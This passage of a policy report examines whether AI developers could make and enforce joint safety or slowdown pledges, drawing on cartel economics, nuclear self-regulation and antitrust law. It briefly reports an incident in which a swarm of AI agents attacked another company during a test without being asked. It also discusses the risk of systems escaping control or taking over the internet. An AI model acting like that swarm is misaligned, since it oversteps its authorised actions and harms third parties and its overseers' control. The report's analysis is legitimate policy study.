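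That Thursday evening, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a memo to his staff that OpenAI also opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". He told CNBC that he did not think the Pentagon should threaten the companies with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production. But he also wrote in the memo that OpenAI would try to reach its own agreement for classified work, one that excluded uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons.

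The situation closely resembled Weingast's model, with OpenAI as the group that the ruler tries to bribe. That group's message mattered most in Cason and Mui's experiments. Altman sent a message about the limits OpenAI would ask for, but he did not promise to stay out of classified work until the Pentagon had settled with Anthropic. Only such a promise would have left the Pentagon without a substitute.

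On Friday 27 February Hegseth announced that he was applying the label to Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

OpenAI maintained that it had kept its limits. In its account of the agreement, it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The contract did allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it would enforce its limits by running the models only in the cloud, keeping control of its own safety systems, and involving staff with security clearances. It claimed these protections were stronger than those in Anthropic's earlier contract. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and that it opposed labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added wording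 that barred the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

If this account is right, OpenAI negotiated much of what Anthropic was punished for demanding, and so did not abandon the principle. Critics worried that a ban based on what is lawful could permit a good deal of surveillance, such as buying personal data from commercial brokers. Either way, OpenAI's agreement made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic. OpenAI's request for lenient treatment of its rival did little to help while OpenAI was supplying the replacement.

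Google later made its own agreement with the Pentagon. When Anthropic sued the government, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

The dispute gives some support to the idea that a shared identity can cross company lines, but only among employees. The signatories took a small personal risk to help a competitor of their employer. The companies offered sympathy and then looked after their own interests, which is unsurprising because they had never promised to do otherwise. This is a single, unusual case, because the other side was the companies' own government. Defying the Pentagon could harm a developer far more than defying a rival would, so the case shows little about how OpenAI or Google would treat a competitor that broke a shared rule.

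### Safety policies with an exception for rivals

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to limit themselves. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI among them. Anthropic also signed. Each company agreed to publish how it measures the risks of its most advanced models. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said the companies had committed, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

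The companies did not agree on how much risk was too much. One company might promise to withhold any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while another sets its limit at 5 per cent. If both built a model with a 3 per cent chance, the first would have to withhold it, but the second could release it without breaking its promise. In Weingast's terms, the companies had not agreed on a common line that all of them would recognise when it was crossed. They had also not appointed anyone to judge breaches.

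The policies that companies then wrote or revised show how they expected to respond to a careless rival. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards its models need. It said that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

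This is easiest to defend when the danger is that people will misuse a model. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents fewer crimes by refusing to give it. The defence is much weaker when the danger is losing control of the model itself, because each careless developer then adds a risk of its own. If two poorly controlled systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping their developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10 per cent.

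Exceptions of this kind could also lead companies to weaken their safeguards when a competitor does. Suppose five companies have safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and each allows itself to drop to 10 points above the lowest score. If one company falls to 50, the other four may drop to 60, and if it then falls to 30, they may drop to 40. OpenAI's conditions would slow this decline, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

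Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world might become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

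Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reply to the case for racing applies to this reasoning too, since a developer that refuses to stop alone may make others less likely to stop. Still, Anthropic was candid about a real difficulty, which is that rivals can easily exploit a promise to pause regardless of what they do. A company that doubts it would keep such a promise does better to say so in advance.

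The condition about a lead greatly weakens the old promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a gap that small doesn't count as a significant lead, Anthropic would seldom have to pause, and two equally matched companies with the same policy might never pause.

OpenAI and Anthropic thus both planned for a rival's defection by deciding how far they would relax their own restraint. Neither promised to act against the rival, so a careless developer that read their policies would find no punishment to fear from them. It would learn only that its competitors might become less careful too, which could shorten its lead.

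### Offers to slow down together

Developers began to talk more openly about joint restraint in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic raised the possibility of a verified pause, in which developers would stop together and could check that the others had stopped. In July employees across the industry petitioned the American government to back an international slowdown. In September the head of Anthropic proposed a plan.

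In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. The damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet. Since similar, less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he urged every frontier company to act as though this one had happened to it.

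Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He proposed that companies continue training but take long enough over each advance to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm they had done so.

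Amodei's plan had three parts:

- Each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, Amodei wrote, because it was legally difficult.
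- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic's offer was unconditional only on evaluators. Anthropic did not promise to hold its own progress to any particular speed if others did the same, so no rival could create a binding agreement by accepting the offer.

The replies were warm but made few commitments. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right," but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the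 Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

Musk's suggestion would address only part of the danger. Withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but the developer can still use that model to build a stronger one, which is the use that worried Amodei. A rival could also keep its promise not to release anything while extending its lead unseen, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model hidden progress makes breaking away more tempting.

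Embedded evaluators could be much more useful because they could reveal a breach sooner. In the earlier example, the other developers responded three months too late. If evaluators noticed the breach in two weeks instead of four months, the response would arrive about two weeks before the defector got out of reach. But the evaluators would have to be free to tell the other companies what they had seen, or at least someone who could act on it.

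Some evidence suggests that outsiders can measure a developer's speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic would hardly have wanted that figure published just as its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, so the finding makes METR's independence more believable.

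The promised access seems to have fallen short, however. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but wrote that neither was giving evaluators everything an employee could see. He blamed the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, a refusal of access is hard to interpret, because the company could be honestly protecting its research methods or hiding a forbidden training run.

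Work on new models continued after the essay. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI based that decision on what it had learned about its own model, not on an agreement with anyone. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with improvements in coding, reasoning and image understanding.

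In the autumn of 2026, the heads of four leading companies all spoke in favour of a slowdown without agreeing on what any of them would have to give up. No developer had promised to release fewer models or to train them more slowly, so none broke a pledge by carrying on. The episode was therefore not a test of whether developers would punish a defector from a joint slowdown.

### The White House accord

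On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*), so it is the voluntary "Joint Commitment" that Londono (2026) discussed in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He thought it was a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions open.

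Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use. The monitoring should cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and prevent models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team should make sure these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them independently. A board committee should oversee everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

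Reporters disagreed about how firm these duties are. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* described them as mandatory for the participants. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, noted that companies "should" adopt the controls and that the document has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it voluntary. The accord contains no penalty for a company that ignores it and no provision for the other signatories to respond.

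The text is closer to self-help than to collective security. The companies declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which makes safety each company's separate duty rather than a joint guarantee. They did not agree to slow down. Trump had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown earlier that month, as Alberto reported, so a text that needed the president's signature was unlikely to include one.

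The accord also covers fewer companies than the Seoul commitments. Amazon, Microsoft and Zhipu AI joined those commitments but did not sign the accord. The absence of any Chinese company matters most, because Amodei and others cite Chinese competition as a reason not to stop.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the accord's controls seem to go little further than what frontier companies had already promised. It suggests that the companies' less prominent agreement to meet regularly to set standards and best practices may matter more, because it might give them some protection under competition law when they cooperate on safety. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to allow such cooperation, and customers had already sued four of the companies for allegedly agreeing to slow their products' improvement.

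Regular meetings could help in the way Weingast's model suggests. If the companies agreed on a list of acts none would tolerate, each would at least recognise an offence. They would still have to decide how to respond and who would bear the burden.

On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and set dates for some of the steps. CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of the meeting:

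| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (a date the companies "will aim" to meet) | 31 January 2027 |

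The dates make the accord easier to check, because anybody can see whether a company has announced an auditor by the end of the year. Judging the auditor's work will be harder. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to risk losing a client. The companies also have not agreed on what an auditor should do if a company refuses to correct a serious fault.

### Anthropic's training delay

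On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. This was the first substantial training delay that a leading developer had presented as a contribution to pacing. The company said the decision was not prompted by an incident or credible suspicion of one.

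The delay was part of a larger shift of effort. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. IANS added that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while testing continued. Smaller research projects went on as before.

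A six-week delay is a significant sacrifice on Amodei's own figures. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, it would give up nearly half its lead. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so the delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that.

Rivals could still doubt how much the delay reveals about Anthropic's intentions. Kydd argues that a sacrifice is convincing only if an actor with worse intentions would not have made it. Anthropic used part of the time to protect its models from theft, which a company that cared only about profit might also want to do. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but a delay is weaker evidence of self-denial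 if shareholders welcome it.

Anthropic did not make its six-week delay conditional on anything its competitors did, so the delay was not a conditional restraint pledge. A rival that used the time to catch up would break no agreement. Gan's model suggests that rivals would slow down only partly in response.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can influence its rivals without an agreement or a threat, through a process he calls a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

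Losing recruits to a more careful rival is the nearest thing to a penalty in any of the developers' promises, although Amodei presents it as an incentive to improve. Anthropic gives up nothing to punish a careless company this way, because it gains by hiring the recruits that company loses. Altman's quick decision to match the commitment on evaluators suggests that a good example can spread. The same pressure is much less likely to make a company give up a lead, because the lead may attract the recruits and customers it wants. thezvi also worried that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they want a job at Anthropic. Amodei acknowledged that a company influences others most when it is ahead, and that getting ahead speeds up the whole field.

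In the same essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that it could be built safely. He added that if Anthropic no longer believed AI could be built safely, it would stop. Unlike the company's February policy, this promise applies whatever rivals do, but outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic should act on it because the trigger is the company's own belief.

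thezvi wanted him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. The answer would make a practical difference. If Amodei said yes, rivals and governments would know that Anthropic was waiting for their agreement, and a developer that was only frightened of being left behind could offer to join. If he said no, assurances from the others would not be enough to make Anthropic stop. thezvi guessed that he would still oppose a full pause.

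Anthropic has shown that it would accept much more restraint if the rules applied to everyone. It will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model that advances its capabilities to help develop a more powerful one, so that researchers have time to examine it. For a legal rule that would also bind competitors, Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days under Anthropic's own rule and 240 to 360 days under the proposed law. A company that adopted the longer wait alone would spend most of the year competing against rivals that were already using their newest models to develop the next ones.

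## What competing firms can do to a defector

None of the developers' promises obliges anyone to punish a rival, so the evidence on whether competing companies would do so comes from cartels instead. The members of a cartel agree to sell less to keep prices high, but each could earn more by secretly selling extra. They can't take a cheat to court, because the agreement itself is now illegal in most countries, so any enforcement has to come from the members themselves.

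### Punishing without knowing who cheated

Many economists have followed George Stigler, who argued in 1964 that the temptation to cheat would undermine most cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel could police itself even if no member can see what the others sell. Their mechanism has four steps:

1. The firms limit their sales, which keeps the price high.
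2. Each firm sees only the market price. It drops if somebody sells too much, but also if customers happen to want less.
3. Whenever the price drops below a set level, every firm goes back to competing for a fixed period, and all of them earn less.
4. The firms then return to the agreement without trying to establish who was to blame.

Suppose each firm earns 3 points a week while all comply and 1 point a week during a price war, and a firm that cheats earns 5 points that week. The price falls below the set level in 10 per cent of weeks if every firm complies and in 50 per cent if one cheats. Cheating therefore gains a firm 2 points and raises the chance of a war by 40 percentage points. If wars last two weeks, the firm would lose at most 1.6 points on average from that added risk, so it would still come out ahead by cheating. Four-week wars are long enough to deter it.

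In this model the threat of a price war deters every firm from cheating, so price wars start only when demand falls. The firms still have to fight them, because ignoring every low price would encourage cheating. In the example, they would spend about 29 per cent of their time in price wars.

Robert Porter tested the idea in 1983 on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It operated openly, since Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, until 1890. The committee gave each railway a share of the traffic and circulated weekly totals. Using records from 1880 to 1886, Porter estimated that prices were about 66 per cent higher during cooperation than during price wars. At those prices the railways carried about a third less freight but earned about 11 per cent more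 revenue. Cooperation broke down several times, mainly in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and the railways restored it. New railways also entered the route in these years, so falls in demand unrelated to cheating may not explain all the price wars.

Laboratory evidence suggests that collusion can be harder to restore after a breakdown than Green and Porter's model implies. In the experiments reported in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, players colluded more when they could monitor one another, as the theory predicts, but permanent price wars described their behaviour better than the model's temporary ones.

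AI developers could copy the mechanism by resuming training whenever a rival's progress looked suspiciously fast. But the models they trained would still exist after the truce, and false alarms would be common, because a rival may progress quickly by finding a better method rather than by breaking a limit. For this kind of punishment to do more good than harm, developers would need much better monitoring than the railways had.

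### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and others last a decade or more. They concluded that cheating only occasionally ends a cartel, and that cartels have more trouble with newcomers to the industry and with market changes that force members to renegotiate.

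*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a study of international cartels, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up. The citric acid cartel of the 1990s had such a scheme, under which a firm that sold more than its quota had to buy acid from firms that had sold less. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart. Retaliation may be a symptom of a failing cartel rather than the cause of its failure, because a cartel has little reason to retaliate until it is already in trouble.

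A pledge among AI developers could require a company that exceeded an agreed limit on training to compensate the others with time on its chips. This would remove some of its advantage without starting a race. However, the conditions that most often break cartels are common in AI, where new developers appear and the technology changes every few months.

The cartel record also makes safety pledges look easier to sustain than they are, in one respect. Cartel members keep their promise because it earns them more money, and each can see the gain in its accounts. A developer that holds back gives up revenue to lower the chance of disaster, a benefit it shares with everyone and can't easily measure.

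### Two industries that policed their own safety

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the companies running American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The political scientist Joseph Rees described its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant in the country.

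The institute sent experienced engineers to inspect each plant and then rated it. Its president discussed the ratings with the chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a company with a bad plant had to face the others. The industry's joint insurer took the ratings into account when it set premiums. Federal law also gave operators a reason to care about one another's reactors, because they all had to share the bill if an accident caused more damage than the plant's own insurance covered.

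Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period, so we can't credit the institute with the whole decline. The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, shows how much the institute relied on the regulator. The institute criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives soon left.

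The chemical industry faced a similar crisis of trust after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices that all its members had to accept. For many years the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

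Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using data on about 3,600 plants and 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Members tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and they improved no faster after the programme began. Some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's good reputation while leaving the effort to others.

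Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. But they also found that membership reduced accidents by about 69 per cent, or three a year for every hundred plants. One explanation is that an accident injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, firms may keep a promise even without penalties when breaking it would hurt them directly.

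Like the nuclear operators, AI developers could all face public anger and strict rules after a disaster at one company. But most American electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they lost no customers when another company's plant did well. AI developers compete as directly as chemical firms do, and they have no joint insurer that could charge a careless member more.

### What a developer can withhold

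Developers do have some means of hurting a rival without a government's help. The table lists the main ones.

| Means | What the defector could lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Recruits, customers and goodwill | Many customers will accept a breach in return for a better model |
| Withheld information | Warnings about attacks and findings from safety research | A less secure defector may endanger everyone |
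| Refused access to models | Products and research tools built on rivals' models | A frontier developer has models of its own |
| Refused cloud computing | Rented computing power | Few developers rent it out, and those that do would lose a large customer |
| Refused chips | Room to expand | The defector keeps the chips it already has |

Only a few firms can impose the more serious penalties. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but also rents it computing power and owns part of it, so it could do Anthropic real damage but would lose money by doing so. A developer that uses its own data centres, or buys computing power from a supplier outside the pledge, would be much harder to penalise this way. Chipmakers could stop supplying any developer that relies on them, but a defector that already has enough chips to finish a forbidden model would not need another delivery for months.

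### The Cursor cut-off

In August 2026 OpenAI moved to withhold its models from a rival. Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed its purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August. Shah and Kalia of Reuters put the price at 60 billion dollars. Cursor let programmers choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract with Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. A clause in the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of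 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not supply future models such as Astra in the meantime.

The threat had obvious gaps. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Existing models would also have stayed available for 76 days after the notice, a long time in a race where the leading companies are only months apart. The cut-off would have made it harder for SpaceX to learn from OpenAI's answers, but would otherwise have done little to stop it from training its own Grok models.

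OpenAI also stood to lose from a cut-off. It had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, and many of its customers reached its models through Cursor. Suppose that 100 programmers use OpenAI's models in Cursor. After a cut-off, 80 stay with Cursor, of whom 50 switch to another developer's model and 30 use their own OpenAI keys. The other 20 move to OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. OpenAI would lose 50 customers and Cursor only 20, so a developer that acts alone may hurt itself more than its target. If the other developers withdrew their models as well, Cursor would have far less to offer the 50 who switched.

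When the deadline arrived on 12 November, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that added Astra and kept its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Reuters reported that the deal included stronger protections over how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs, but that neither company had disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI may have got what it wanted by threatening to leave, or it may have decided that it did not want to lose the business. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the contract.

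OpenAI acted alone, under its own contract, and complained about broken terms of service rather than unsafe training, so the cut-off did not enforce a joint pledge. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool. Both cases show that developers will refuse to supply a competitor when it suits them, but not that they would do so to uphold a shared rule.

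### Why an effective pledge is legally dangerous

If a refusal works best when several developers join in, they have to agree on it, and American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons.

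A joint pause in training could count as a limit on output. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause work also make it easier to attack in court. A reliable pause needs a firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, a way to check compliance and consequences for anyone who defects. Each of these helps a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

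An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), compared versions of a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In every version, testers look for dangerous abilities in new models. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until the danger is under control.

| Version | Why the others stop | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
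|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each has promised the same auditor to stop when told | Easier to defend, but it may still work like a joint limit on output |
| Pausing agreement | They have promised one another | Considerable; a court may find it illegal *per se* |
| Pausing requirement | The law orders them to | None |

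Among the versions of the pledge that developers could arrange by themselves, stronger commitments carry more legal risk. Voluntary pausing is legally safe but gives a frightened developer no assurance that anyone else will stop.

Safety may not be an adequate defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court rejected this as an attack on the Sherman Act itself, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thought a court might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing. But a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation.

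Punishing a defector adds another legal danger, because an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is a boycott. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs. The guild inspected shops for copies, held hearings and fined members who supplied a blacklisted shop. The guild had nearly everything this report describes as necessary for a credible pledge. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and that the harm from copying did not excuse it. Courts now judge some boycotts under the rule of reason, but developers who jointly cut off a careless rival would still be taking a serious risk.

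### What developers can safely do together

Many forms of cooperation are much less risky, such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents, sharing methods for making models safer and helping to write technical standards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept the companies from including unreleased models, which would have revealed more. It also notes that even OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival might become an unlawful agreement once OpenAI and the rival settled the details.

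Companies already have some protection from antitrust law. A 2015 law lets them share information about cyber threats, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. The act also lets companies that notify the government limit any damages to the harm they actually caused, instead of the usual three times that amount.

The difference between ordinary and triple damages could decide whether a developer takes part. Suppose a developer would gain 2 points from joining a project and sees a 10 per cent chance of a court finding that the project had cost customers 10 points. Its expected loss is 1 point in ordinary damages but 3 in triple damages, so it would join only if the law limited it to ordinary damages. However, the law on joint research does not cover agreements to restrict output, such as a pause.

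Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes much the same distinction. Sharing technical details of an attack or a fault resembles the sharing of cyber-threat information that regulators endorsed in 2014. A pledge to hold back has to settle release dates, training investment or the pace of progress, and discussions of these are much closer to the decisions on which companies are supposed to compete.

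### The suit of 18 September

Six days after Amodei's September essay and his rivals' warm replies, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make paid subscriptions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok less valuable. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

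The plaintiffs objected to rivals deciding together to slow down. They accepted that a company may slow down on its own or ask the government for rules or an exemption, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reported. They argued that the law does not let competitors decide "that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

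To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one, especially as none of the four companies had promised to train more slowly. The plaintiffs also cited the July statement by employees of several developers, but it asked governments to act. Private talks between the companies might be stronger evidence. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, but those talks would prove little if they covered only testing and security.

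The companies' best defence is therefore that they made no binding commitment. A binding pledge with inspectors and penalties would have given the plaintiffs a much stronger case, so even a weak suit gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

### Should the law make an exception?

Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had gone beyond Amodei's request for a narrow waiver and approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had tried to attach an exemption to a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

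Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were seeking protection from challengers, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for everyone else.

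Evidence from cartels makes this worry reasonable. Newcomers are among the greatest threats to a cartel, and Levenstein and Suslow found that sophisticated cartels take steps to keep them out. Developers with an honest safety pledge would have the same problem, since a newcomer that ignored the pledge could overtake them all. Their measures against a reckless newcomer might look identical to measures against an unwelcome competitor. A joint slowdown could also save the leading companies a lot of money on chips while they kept their customers.

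Other critics thought an exemption unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who once led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not forbid genuine cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's head in September, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gathered antitrust experts' views on an exemption. Most opposed one but saw value in official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition.

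These answers are convincing for joint testing and shared warnings, but much less so for a pledge to hold back and punish anyone who does not. Guidance describes how the federal agencies intend to use their powers. It may influence a judge, but it does not stop customers or state governments from suing. Another of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety against competition. If they are not, even a well-designed pause would be open to legal challenge.

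Felstead proposed a compromise in which Congress could extend the law on joint research to cover limits on output that respond to a specific danger, expire after a set time and go through an open process that others can review. This change would let developers make a conditional restraint pledge with less fear of a lawsuit. It would not clearly allow them to boycott a developer that had never signed, even though such a developer could do the most damage to the pledge.

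## Can governments make a pledge among developers binding?

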